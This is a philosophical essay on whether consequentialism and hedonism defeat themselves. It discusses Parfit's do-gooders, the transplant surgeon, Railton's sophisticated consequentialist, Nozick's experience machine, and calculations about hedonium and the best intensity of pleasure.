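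Parfit thinks that few real pairs of people face this dilemma, since one person's choice usually affects what the other does later. Large groups face it all the time. In a town of 1,000 residents, for example, spending an afternoon mending the pumps might lower the helper's happiness by 1 unit and raise every resident's by 0.005 units. Each resident would then be 0.995 units worse off by helping than by not helping, whatever the others do. But if everyone helps, each resident gains 5 units and loses only 1.

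Now suppose that Rosa and Tom both want the total time served to be as short as possible. Staying silent cuts the total from 20 years to 12 if the other confesses, and from 12 to 4 if the other doesn't, so both will stay silent. Consequentialism gives everyone the same aim, so it can't be directly self-defeating, for the reason Parfit gave about groups that produce the best possible outcome.

Ordinary morality can fail in this way because it gives different people different aims. Parents, for example, are supposed to put their own children first. Two parents might each have to choose between giving their own child a small benefit and giving the other's child a larger one, with neither able to affect the other's choice. If both put their own child first, both children get the small benefit instead of the larger one.

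Parfit does not think the prisoners' ten-year sentences refute the self-interest theory, even on its own terms. The theory is about what is rational for each person, and each prisoner did as well as possible given what the other did. If they had been choosing a rule for both to follow, self-interest would have led them to choose one against confessing.

### A world of do-gooders

Consequentialism can be indirectly self-defeating. Parfit imagines a world of "pure do-gooders", who are always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. Most people's happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do their work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, because they would be busy improving the world as a whole. Parfit thinks this would probably reduce total happiness enormously, even if each of their acts were the best available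 at the time. He assumes this without trying to prove it.

Pure do-gooders would also be prone to deceive themselves. A man who wants someone dead can easily convince himself that the world would be better without that person. Parfit concludes that people should be strongly disposed not to kill unless they believe killing would make the outcome very much better.

The harm done by pure do-gooders depends on how many there are. In January 1983, Parfit noted that most people would go on loving their families and friends, and that he could fairly easily prevent a great deal of suffering. The outcome might therefore be better if he became a pure do-gooder, although it would be worse if everyone did.

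### The surgeon and the five patients

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson popularised the case of a surgeon with five dying patients who each need a different organ. A healthy man whose organs would suit all of them comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could save the five by killing him and transplanting his organs. Someone naively maximising lives saved, or happiness, would count a net gain of four lives and operate.

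The calculation changes if surgeons make a habit of this. Suppose that a region's hospitals save 400 lives a year through ordinary treatment, and that their surgeons begin to kill ten healthy visitors a year to save fifty patients. At first, the region gains forty lives a year. If suspicion then keeps one patient in ten away, and those patients are as ill as the rest, ordinary treatment saves forty fewer lives and the gain disappears. If it keeps one in four away, ordinary treatment saves a hundred fewer, a net loss of sixty lives a year. This count leaves out people's fear and the organs lost when families stop agreeing to donate.

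A surgeon might answer that he will do it only once and tell nobody. Suppose that discovery would frighten enough people away from hospitals to cost 400 lives over the following years, and let p be the probability of discovery. The expected gain is then 4 − 400p lives, which is positive only if p is below one in a hundred. If p is one in ten, he should expect a net loss of 36 lives. It would be hard to be sure enough of secrecy, because nurses, pathologists and the dead man's family might all ask questions. His own estimate of p is also suspect, because he has already persuaded himself that the killing is justified.

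Philosophers often remove these problems by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, all five transplants will succeed, and the surgeon will be no more likely to kill again. Killing the man then produces more of what the utilitarian measures than any alternative, so the plan doesn't defeat itself. A critic who still thinks the killing is wrong must appeal to something besides the total, such as the man's right not to be killed.

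A consequentialist could try to include this in the total by counting a murder as a worse outcome than a death from disease, but to rule out the killing he would have to count one murder as worse than five such deaths. Parfit describes a case that makes this hard to accept. A man who is about to die intends to murder Y, while Z is about to die in a forest fire. You can try either to dissuade the man or to rescue Z, and you have a slightly better chance of rescuing Z. Many people think you should try to rescue Z, which suggests that they don't regard the murder as a worse outcome than the accident. Someone who thought the murder more than five times as bad would have to leave five people in the fire to prevent it.

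A utilitarian can instead accept that the killing would be right in the stipulated case, but still want surgeons who would refuse. Parfit imagines a consequentialist called Clare, who refrains from killing someone although she believes, correctly, that killing him would make the outcome better. By her own theory she acts wrongly, but she does so because of a strong disposition not to kill. Since it would be wrong for her to lose that disposition, Parfit says she deserves no blame, and calls this "blameless wrongdoing". This is a good account of what sort of surgeon to train, since no real surgeon is ever guaranteed secrecy, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a surgeon who refused would be doing the right thing.

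### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

Utilitarians reply that a standard of rightness need not also be a decision procedure, the method people use to choose. Railton separates the two by defining objective and subjective consequentialism. Under objective consequentialism, an act is right if it would in fact do more good than any other available act. Under subjective consequentialism, people facing a choice should always try to work out which act would do the most good, and then try to do it. Someone can accept the objective form and reject the subjective one.

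Railton describes several cases in which people would do worse by deliberating. Emergencies can leave no time for it. A timid employee knows that if he stops to think about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker must not reflect on how important it is to concentrate. Someone who tried to calculate everything would also have to calculate how long to spend on each calculation, then how long to spend on that second calculation, and so on without end.

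R. M. Hare (1981) developed the distinction into a theory of two levels in *Moral Thinking*. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, learned so well that they feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias, who would need only the critical level. Hare thought that people, who lack these advantages, should do most of their moral thinking at the intuitive level. Hare's surgeon doesn't consider killing his visitor for his organs, because he has learned not to kill patients.

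The two levels are hard for one person to keep apart. A surgeon who understands why he learned the rule also understands that breaking it would do more good in rare cases, and he may think he has found one. Present-day defenders of "prudent" utilitarianism respond by comparing a naive utilitarian to an archer who ignores the wind, aims straight at the target and misses. A better archer aims to one side in order to hit the target.

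J. L. Mackie listed reasons why people may serve a moral theory's aim better by not pursuing it directly. People lack the time and information to calculate the effects of each act, favour themselves and those they love, and may be too weak-willed to do what they conclude is right. Others may misuse a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones, and few people will live up to a morality that is too demanding.

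On this view, the surgeon's rough calculation doesn't give him the real expected value of killing the man, because it leaves out how often people who reason their way to a killing turn out to be mistaken. If they nearly always are, his finding that he would save four lives is weak evidence for killing, and the rule against killing patients is strong evidence against it. The surgeon is still trying to do the act with the best expected results. A rule utilitarian, by contrast, thinks an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would be best for people in general to accept. Railton rejects that view because obeying those rules could be disastrous when others don't.

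The prudent utilitarian's argument is convincing about the surgeon, but it is less clear how well it prevents believers from misapplying the theory, since a reckless person can easily think himself prudent. In *The abusability objection*, Chappell (2023) considers the risk that mistaken appeals to the greater good will lead people to do horrifically harmful things. He questions whether this would count against utilitarianism, even if it meant that people should not accept the theory.

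Critics raised a similar worry after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had described himself as a utilitarian. They argued that utilitarians should examine whether their way of thinking makes some people dangerous to others. Defenders answered that utilitarianism, properly understood, condemns reckless and criminal behaviour. Both sides may be right, because people who try to follow a theory can do things it doesn't justify. Whether utilitarianism is indirectly self-defeating depends partly on the answer to the critics' question, since Parfit's definition concerns what happens when people try to achieve a theory's aims.

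### Juan, Linda and one thought too many

Railton also uses the distinction to explain how a consequentialist could love someone. He first describes John, who takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are in a good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne might well be hurt by this. Railton then describes Juan, whose friend remarks on how well he treats his wife, Linda. Juan answers, "I love Linda. I even like her." The friend has to ask about needier people before Juan adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs.

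Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan is committed to living in the way that does the most good, but he doesn't insist on any particular way of making decisions. He usually acts out of love, though he would try to change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible.

Railton imagines a couple, Juan and Linda, who live apart and normally see each other every other week. One week, when Linda seems depressed, Juan makes an extra trip. The fare would have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Railton supposes that this would have done more good, even counting Linda's low mood and Juan's guilt. Juan knows this and goes anyway, so he does the wrong thing by the consequentialist standard. But a man who would have given the money to Oxfam would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might become more cynical and self-centred and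 do less good over his life. Juan may therefore be right to have a character that sometimes makes him knowingly do wrong, much as Kate is right to keep her passion for her books.

Juan's trip could be wrong even if it comes from the character he ought to have, as an example from Parfit suggests. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The criminal will later threaten to use the film to ruin the man's career unless he helps with minor crimes. The man should agree to be filmed, though he knows that he will give in to the later threats. He can't escape by giving up his career, because the criminal would then kill the children. So he ought to become, and remain, someone who will help with the crimes. But he still acts wrongly each time he helps, because he does it only to save his career.

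The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that utilitarianism misrepresents what people's commitments mean to them. In his most famous example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If the man thinks that she is his wife and that morality permits him to save his wife in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many". Chappell (2017) describes the resulting caricature of the consequentialist as a cold, calculating person who treats other people as mere "receptacles of value".

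*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, sets out two replies. Railton's is to let people have non-utilitarian motives. The other is that utilitarian concern already includes direct concern for particular people. A man who wants everyone to do well can want his wife to do well for her own sake, since she is one of those people. This reply explains how he can avoid treating her as a means, but it doesn't explain why he should care about her more than about a stranger.

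In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton misidentifies the source of the problem. Juan doesn't have to think about the overall good when he visits Linda, but his commitment to it still governs the marriage, and they hold that such conditions partly determine what kind of relationship it is. Railton had anticipated something like this. He points out that most real commitments depend on something, and that a man who loves both his wife and his child can't let both commitments override everything. Anyone who thinks Juan's love is defective must show that the particular condition he places on it would damage the marriage. Many people would be happy to hear that their husband would leave them if they became cruel, but fewer would like to hear that he would leave if he could do more good elsewhere. Railton's reply makes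 conditional love seem normal, but it doesn't quite show that Juan's condition is harmless.

Williams also objected to "negative responsibility", the idea that someone who could have done more good is responsible for the shortfall. He argued that people who accepted it would have to be ready to abandon the projects that give their lives meaning. Railton accepts that his view is demanding, but argues that its demands depend on the state of the world and its institutions. Where there is a good public system of disaster relief, for instance, people usually shouldn't leave what they're doing to rush to help. He admits that this doesn't fully answer Williams.

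### A morality kept secret

If people do more good when they don't think like utilitarians, perhaps most of them should not believe in utilitarianism. Sidgwick accepted this implication. He thought that an act could be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, as the stipulated surgeon case seems to require. He added that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, because it treats most people as colonial officials treated the people they ruled. According to Parfit, Sidgwick regretted his conclusion but did not think that his regret was a reason to doubt it.

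Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that everyone should cause himself to believe some other theory. Williams thought that consequentialism would no longer deserve the name if this happened, since it would determine "nothing of how thought in the world is conducted". Parfit finds this puzzling, because the theory would still require people to think in whatever way had the best results, and they would hold their new beliefs because they had once accepted it.

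A moral theory can be true even if people should not believe it. Railton imagines a demon who will punish humanity terribly unless people follow Immanuel Kant's morality, which consequentialists reject. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase all memory of consequentialism, but the demon's threats would not be evidence that Kant was right. Parfit imagines that Satan knows which moral theory is best and makes belief in it have bad effects by the theory's own standard. If the best theory forbids deceit, for example, people who believe it become more deceitful despite themselves, but it is still the best theory.

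These examples support Parfit's main conclusion, that indirect self-defeat does not make a theory false. The harm comes from motives and beliefs that the theory itself gives people reason to change. Parfit thinks the situation of people who couldn't change them would be depressing but would not count against the theory.

The conclusion depends on what a moral theory is. The philosopher John Rawls held that a moral theory must be one that everyone could accept and publicly acknowledge to one another. Railton objects that this begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts promoting a moral theory from being judged by its results. But if people construct morality in order to live together, it is reasonable to require that they can state it openly. Parfit concedes that on such a view a moral theory can't be self-effacing, and he doesn't try to settle which view is correct. So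 Williams can accept everything Parfit proves about self-defeat and still reject a morality that only a few people may know about.

Parfit doubts that consequentialism would be wholly self-effacing in practice. If everyone came to believe a different morality and forgot why, nobody would have a reason to revise it when circumstances changed, even if it had begun to make nuclear war more likely. He suggests that a few people should go on believing in consequentialism and keep evidence of how everyone else came by their beliefs, which they could reveal if disaster threatened. These few need not govern or have special status. But until they spoke up, they would be hiding from everyone else the real reason for their moral beliefs, much as Sidgwick's enlightened few would have done.

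## Worlds designed for maximum happiness and what they leave out

The surgeon and the pure do-gooders fell short of their own aims because of side effects. Some writers have imagined designs that produce the intended happiness without such side effects, but many people still recoil from the results.

### Beings with a single function

*In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, a comic story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem that appeared in English in 1973, is about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot friends who travel between planets and build fantastic machines. They have made peace between kingdoms and defeated tyrants, but Trurl is gloomy about his career and complains that they have never produced "Absolute Happiness". Klapaucius tells him to come to his senses. In Klapaucius's view, it is possible to relieve some of life's cares and see that justice is done, but no known machinery can create happiness.

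Klapaucius reminds him of Bonhomius, a hermit who tried to make the whole universe happy with a drug called Altruizine. Gräfrath (2003) recounts that earlier story in *Futurologie und Pessimismus*. With Altruizine in the drinking water, everyone felt the feelings of everyone else within 400 paces, which should have led to sympathy and solidarity. But when a widow mourned her husband, her neighbours felt her grief, found they couldn't console her, and drove her out of town with stones.

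Trurl's new plan is to construct entirely new beings whose only function is to be happy, which might avoid this kind of failure. In Gräfrath's account, Klapaucius grants for the sake of argument that Trurl might succeed, but objects that he would first have to prove that not existing is worse in every respect than existing. Klapaucius adds that happy beings could not make up for past suffering or the misery that still fills the universe, any more than a calm day means that there was no storm the day before.

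A machine in the Altruizine story raises related doubts. It comes from a civilisation that has tried 64,513 times to make others happy and failed every time. One remaining option is to change people's characters until they are happy, but the machine regards this as psychic murder because it would replace them with different people. Another is to create a new universe of happy beings, but the machine can't see why anyone should do this for creatures who don't exist.

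Someone who wants the largest total of happiness can answer all of these objections by saying that happy new beings make the total larger, whoever they are and whatever happened before. Klapaucius and the machine are questioning whether happiness should be added up in this way, so their objections would stand even if Trurl's beings were as happy as he hoped.

Lem also made fun of the wish to measure happiness. According to *Mathematics as a Tool for Literary Analysis* (2019), he defined happiness and supplied a unit for measuring it and a recipe for producing it. In *Measure happiness*, Sierotowicz and Sierotowicz (2024) consider the definition precise enough for a mathematical model of how intensely a person feels happiness in different situations.

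### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to consider a similar offer for themselves. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted by stimulating her brain while she floated in a tank. She could have the experience of writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone who loved her back. She could program a week or the rest of her life, and once inside she would not remember plugging in. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel to us.

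Robert Nozick suggested that we want to do certain things, not only feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in the tank of his imagined experience machine is neither brave nor kind. We may also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, reports that many leading philosophers of value treat the experience machine as the definitive reply to hedonism, and that anthologies often offer no other. He defends hedonism but rejects two easy explanations of why someone might refuse to plug in. The first is that the machine could break down or its operators could turn out to be sadists, but we can easily imagine a reliable machine and a free trial. The second is that the person might dread the moments between deciding and plugging in. But a lifetime of bliss would outweigh those moments,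 and she would hardly feel the dread unless she already cared about something besides her experiences.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which someone is put in an experience machine against her will. Phoebe is a physicist with a loving family and a theory that may win her a Nobel Prize. She has signed a public declaration that nobody may put her in such a machine, and has hung a copy on her front door. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her, puts her in one, and leaves her family with a non-conscious android that they can't tell from her. Phoebe now feels more pleasure and less pain, but the people around her are simulated and the theories she works on are false even of her simulated world.

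For Carlsmith, the strongest intuition here is that Allan wronged Phoebe by putting her in the machine after she had said no, whether or not her life became worse. This complaint concerns how she got into the machine, so it would disappear if she had volunteered, while Nozick's would remain.

### Hedonium

Nozick's machine still contains a human being, with a body to keep alive and a memory full of things unrelated to pleasure. If pleasure is all that matters, most of that is wasted. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers what happens when engineers remove the waste. He starts from computronium, a hypothetical material that turns matter and energy into computation as efficiently as possible, and assumes that software running on it could be conscious. Hedonium is computronium optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium is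 the equivalent for pain.

A unit of pleasure is a hedon, so the efficiency of hedonium is a number of hedons per joule, which Shulman calls H. The efficiency of dolorium, in units of pain per joule, is D. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy, a hedonist who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain could approximate the result as

(expected energy spent on hedonium × H) − (expected energy spent on dolorium × D).

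The formula leaves out human and animal lives because Shulman thinks they would be negligible. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses, and living things get very little pleasure or pain from the energy they do use.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use about 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, more than two thousand trillion times as much. Even if hedonium produced no more pleasure per watt than a human brain on an ordinary day, one trillionth of the Sun's output would yield over two thousand times as much pleasure as all of humanity. Shulman expects hedonium to be far more efficient than that, and the galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars.

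Shulman's default expectation is that H equals D. Humans may be able to feel more intense pain than pleasure, but he attributes this to evolution. An animal loses more potential offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating, so the pain of the injury is stronger than the pleasure of mating. Designers of hedonium would not have to preserve that imbalance. A reader commented that pain might be easier to produce because far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and Shulman replied that this link between pain and damage need not hold for artificial minds. If he is right, the sum is positive whenever the galaxy contains moderately more hedonium than dolorium, although people who give extra weight to suffering would require a larger margin.

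Shulman works out what a certain kind of hedonist ought to count, but he does not recommend any of this. To conclude that we should build hedonium, a hedonist about well-being must also believe that an outcome is better the more pleasure it contains in total, and that the pleasure of beings who would not otherwise exist counts as much as anyone else's. Silverstein defends only hedonism about well-being, so someone could accept his whole argument and see no reason to build hedonium.

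### What is missing from these worlds

The obvious complaint about such designs is that they leave out nearly everything people value. It can be set out as an argument:

1. These worlds contain little or no knowledge, friendship, achievement or variety.
2. Knowledge, friendship, achievement and variety are good in themselves.
3. If a world lacks things that are good in themselves, its total of pleasure overstates how good it is.
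4. So these worlds are worse than their scores suggest.

Premise 1 is truer of some designs than others. A person in the experience machine can have a wide variety of experiences, including some that feel just like friendship, but she has no friends. Hedonium may lack even the feeling of friendship. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* points out that people who imagine a galaxy full of pleasure tend to picture simulated people who meet, learn things and make art. The most efficient source of pleasure might instead be the moment when a woman accepts her boyfriend's proposal, repeated for ever without the courtship before it, or an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold.

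Companionship could be one of the first things a designer leaves out to maximise total happiness. The essay compares simulated societies to online games, which slow down when many players gather in one place because each player's computer has to keep track of all the others. A hundred players have 4,950 possible pairings. If a hundred simulated castaways each lived alone on an island, the simulation would have to track only trees and rocks around each of them. Even if the castaways were somewhat less happy than people in a town, a designer might be able to run so many more of them that total happiness would be higher.

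Pluralists and monists disagree about premise 2. Pluralists accept it because these goods seem worth having even when they bring no extra pleasure. A monist who thinks pleasure is the only good can reply that friendship, knowledge and achievement appeal to us because they are among our most dependable sources of pleasure. Monism also makes worlds easier to rank, since a pluralist must decide how much friendship is worth how much pleasure. That is an advantage in making decisions, but it is weak evidence that pleasure is the only good, because value may be hard to measure.

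Even if both premises are true, a pluralist could still choose hedonium. The argument shows that hedonium is less valuable than its amount of pleasure suggests, but not that any alternative is better. Suppose hedonium yields 1,000 times as much pleasure per joule as a simulated society with friends, schools and theatres. If a pluralist adds the goods together, she should prefer the society only if she thinks its other goods are worth more than 999 times its pleasure. Few people would feel confident making that comparison.

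She might do better to deny that pleasure keeps its full value on its own. If a unit of pleasure outside anything like a life is worth only a ten-thousandth of a unit inside one, hedonium has 0.1 units of value for every 1 that the society gets from pleasure alone. She could also hold that each additional unit of the same good adds less value than the last. Either way, she needs a view about how goods combine, as well as which things are good.

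### Yudkowsky's pill and Rawls's dominant end

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes roughly the first of these routes in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Stock was surprised, which surprised Yudkowsky.

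Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values being free of the pain, but this doesn't make it the most important reason for what he does. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist has to show that happiness is the only consideration in every decision, not just one of them or even the most important.

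Yudkowsky thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if someone really discovers something and enjoys doing so. The pill supplies the joy without the discovery. He also sees no value in a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever look at them. G. E. Moore would have disagreed, because he thought a beautiful world was better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. Yudkowsky would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless characters in a simulation, even if they never found out. He also cares whether people reach a good future by their own efforts or because somebody steers them there.

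In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls describes a "dominant end", a single aim to which a person subordinates all others. He grants that having one does not strictly violate the principles of rational choice, but says it "still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad", because human aims are of many different kinds and such a person puts the whole self in the service of one of them. Rawls doubts that pleasure would even make choices simple. Someone who aims only at pleasure still has to choose between a short, intense pleasure of one kind and a long, mild pleasure of another, and so still faces the problem of weighing different aims.

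A hedonist can avoid part of Rawls's criticism by separating the standard from the motive, as Railton did. The hedonist then judges a life by its happiness but can still care about friends and hobbies for their own sake. This reply works for human lives but less well for hedonium, because a world of hedonium contains none of these other aims and is better without them by the hedonist's own standard.

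### How hedonists reply

Silverstein accepts that Nozick's experience machine shows we care about more than our experiences, but denies that this settles what is good for us. Nozick moves between asking what we care about and asking what "matters", an ambiguous word. It can matter to a person whether it rains today, in the sense that she hopes it won't, without the weather being part of her well-being. So her refusal to plug in shows that she wants a real life, but a further argument is needed to show that a real life is better for her.

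Silverstein also explains why we recoil from the machine. People repeatedly learn that being deceived usually ends in suffering, so they become strongly attached to reality. The attachment persists even in the one imaginary case where deception would do no harm. Sidgwick's tennis player came to care about winning in much the same way. On Silverstein's account, our intuitions about the machine get their strength from happiness, so it would be odd to use them as proof that something besides happiness is good.

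This weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't establish hedonism. A desire that begins as a means to happiness can still be for something valuable, just as a child who reads for praise may discover that books are worth reading. Philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what one wants will also reject the distinction between what people care about and what is good for them. For these philosophers, a person who wants real friends is worse off with imaginary ones because she wants real ones, however she came to want them.

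Another hedonist reply is that people may prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, they divided almost evenly. When he told them that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, a large majority chose to stay.

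If people valued contact with reality more than any amount of comfort, far more of them should have wanted to leave. De Brigard's results suggest that some of the resistance to Nozick's machine comes from a bias towards the status quo. But they don't fit pure hedonism very well either, because about half the students in the first group were willing to give up a familiar life for an unknown one merely because it was real. Some of those who stayed may also have been thinking of friends and family in the simulation, whom they would have believed were real until a moment before.

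Carlsmith is not a hedonist, but he has a reply to people who find hedonium empty. They tend to imagine a rat twitching on a drug drip, whereas he thinks optimal pleasure would seem quite different to anyone who could feel it, as "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". An outside observer who sees only identical blocks of matter is poorly placed to judge what it would be like. This is a good answer to people who dislike hedonium because it sounds boring, since boredom is unpleasant and hedonium would contain none. It doesn't answer people who object to the absence of actual friends, because a feeling of love wouldn't provide them.

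In the 2020s, some enthusiasts have gone further and defended hedonium as the goal that people should give to advanced AI. They argue that most of us already want hedonium but don't recognise it as what we want. A man used to one-dollar bills may choose the thicker of two piles of money because thicker piles have always been worth more, and overlook that the thin pile is made of hundreds. In the same way, they say, people associate happiness with human bodies and changing scenery, and mistake these for what they want.

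Variety is their best example. Most people would rather spend five seconds on a beach and five at a waterfall than ten seconds on the beach, even if told that every second will be equally pleasant. They are probably imagining the lift from a change of scene. But the stated pleasantness already includes that lift, so they are counting it twice. Some of the appeal of variety surely comes from this mistake.

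The explanation is harder to extend to everything else. The man with the money already wants the most valuable pile, and anyone can check his choice by reading the numbers on the notes. But pluralists dispute that pleasure is what we want the most of. Defenders of hedonium reply that a complete account of everyone's experiences is a complete account of the world, so only experiences could make one outcome better than another. Even if that were true, it would not follow that value is the sum of the pleasure in each moment. A complete list of experiences would also show whether the same moment occurs a trillion times, and someone could reasonably care about that.

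Some hedonists argue, more ambitiously, that pleasure is the only thing whose value we can know directly. When you sink into a hot bath, they say, you are as sure that the feeling is good as you are of how red looks to you, and nobody can know the value of friendship this way. Carlsmith replies that feeling pleasure tells you what pleasure is like, which is a fact about how things are. It doesn't settle whether pleasure is good, let alone whether anything else is.

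### What a convinced hedonist can accept

A hedonist can therefore accept all of premise 1 and grant that hedonium contains no friends, discoveries or works of art, and that humans would miss them terribly. She rejects premise 2, because she values these things only as means to happiness, and hedonium provides happiness without them. The argument shows that her plan is worse by values she doesn't share, but it gives her no reason to think that the plan defeats itself.

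The argument can still change the minds of people who only thought they were hedonists. As a test, the essay on hedonic utilitarians asks whether, if the butterfly really did turn out to be the most efficient source of pleasure, it would be right to fill the universe with copies of that single moment. Some people will avoid the question by answering that this could never happen, because pleasure requires consciousness and perhaps consciousness requires something like a human life. An economist who cared about national income for its own sake would want it to rise even where it made people worse off. If he says he would stop wanting it in such a case, then he cared about welfare, even if in practice a rise in income never makes people worse off.

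Anyone who would refuse to make the butterflies values something besides pleasure. She could say that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life, but then she has to explain what a life adds, and her explanation will probably mention some of the goods in premise 2. Her view may also exclude the pleasures of some animals. A hedonist who would make the butterflies is consistent, however strange her position looks. To change her mind on her own terms, critics would have to show that the butterflies contain less pleasure than she thinks.

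## Why the most blissful design may contain less happiness

A hedonist who wants to fill the universe with copies of one ecstatic moment relies on several assumptions besides hedonism. These are that intense pleasure is a good use of energy, that something so simple can be happy, that every copy adds to the total, and that nobody will ever need to change the design. If any of them is false, another plan might contain more happiness, and she would have to prefer it by her own criterion.

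### What ecstasy costs

Very many mild experiences can add up to a large total of pleasure, although people tend to picture hedonium as ecstatic. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman's essay on the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain, points out that hardware built for a hedonistic utilitarian would maximise the sum of pleasure, not its intensity. He considers it an open question whether such hardware would produce more pleasure by concentrating it in fewer, more intense experiences or by spreading it across many milder ones.

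In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers self-replicating robots that spread through the universe producing happy experiences. He supposes that each further step up in intensity takes more resources than the last. A robot that stayed to perfect one planet would use more and more resources for each improvement, when it could have moved on and made the easier early improvements elsewhere. The robots would therefore produce more total welfare by leaving a mix of mediocre experiences on each planet.

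An invented model, which is not Trammell's, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a mind with pleasure of intensity h costs 1 + h² units of energy. The 1 pays for having a mind at all, and the h² pays for its pleasure. A budget B then buys B/(1 + h²) minds, and their total pleasure is

T(h) = hB/(1 + h²).

With a budget of 1,010, a designer can make either 10 ecstatic minds with 10 units of pleasure each or 505 contented minds with 1 unit each. The ecstatic design yields 100 units in total, and the contented one yields 505. In general, a budget B yields a total pleasure T of 0.5B at intensity h = 1 and about 0.099B at h = 10. T is highest at h = 1 because its slope, B(1 − h²)/(1 + h²)², is positive below 1 and negative above it.

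So a hedonist who wanted to fill the universe with rapture should instead fill it with an enormous population that feels mildly pleased, which is almost as strange. Parfit called a similar result the repugnant conclusion. If only total wellbeing counts, then for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The largest of his populations has only "muzak and potatoes", a phrase quoted in *reflections on repugnant conclusion* (2023). Trammell's title seems to allude to this phrase.

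Trammell adds that a finite time horizon generally raises the best intensity again, because expansion brings diminishing returns. In the invented model, suppose a robot uses energy on each mind only once, when building it. The robot has covered a planet with minds at h = 1 and has 6 units of energy left. It could raise two of these minds to h = 2, using 3 units of energy on each, which would add 2 units of pleasure a year. Or it could build three new minds at h = 1 on another planet, which would add 3 units of pleasure a year, but only after a twenty-year journey.

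If the universe will last another hundred years, moving on yields 3 × 80 = 240 units and staying yields 200. If it will last only fifty, moving on yields 90 and staying yields 100. The robot should stay and make its existing minds happier whenever fewer than sixty years remain. Running out of empty planets would also favour staying.

The result also depends on how resource use rises with intensity, which nobody knows. If a bare mind needs F units of resources instead of 1, the best intensity becomes √F, so minds that need more resources to begin with should be happier. If intensity takes fewer resources per unit as it increases, the most ecstatic design could produce the most happiness. Human brains offer a little evidence that intense pleasure needs hardly any extra energy. A brain uses roughly the same power whether its owner is mildly pleased or overjoyed, and some researchers suspect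 that the most intense human pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. But resource use could still climb steeply beyond the range of human feeling, where a designer of hedonium would want to work.

### Whether pleasure comes in units

All these sums treat pleasure as something that comes in units, but Knutsson doubts that anyone has explained what the units are. Shulman expected that optimised hardware could produce as many units of pleasure per joule as units of pain. Knutsson compares this to asking whether a joule could produce more "fearons", units of fear, or "pridons", units of pride. That question has no answer until somebody says what one fearon is. He worries more about whether pleasure and pain are quantities that people can add and subtract than about how to measure them.

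One academic proposal defines a unit of pleasure as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. An experimenter could perhaps count these differences in moderately pleased volunteers, but it is much less clear what would count as one in optimised hardware. Knutsson suspects that building a machine to produce as many of them as possible might seem like cheating, since the machine could score far higher than a human without appearing to feel more pleasure in any sense that matters.

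The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of the ecstatic and mildly contented designs. Suppose that two designers agree about which experiences are more intense, but one scores them h and the other scores the same experiences u = h². On the second designer's scale, each mind uses 1 + u units of resources, so B units produce a total of uB/(1 + u), which keeps rising as u rises. An experience that her colleague scores as 10 scores 100 on her scale, so the ecstatic design gives her about 0.99B, while mild contentment gives 0.5B. The designers are considering the same minds but recommend opposite plans. Unless one of the scales is correct, neither design contains more happiness than the other.

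A hedonist could try to find the correct scale in people's choices. If someone who knows both feelings would give up at most ten minutes of contentment for one minute of ecstasy, then perhaps ecstasy is ten times as intense. Shulman mentions such evidence, along with the number of neurons involved, but Knutsson asks how it is supposed to support equal efficiency. These choices may also reflect what people want rather than how much pleasure they feel, and they are weak evidence about minds unlike any human's. A hedonist should therefore have little confidence in any calculation of the best intensity, though this doesn't make mild contentment the better plan.

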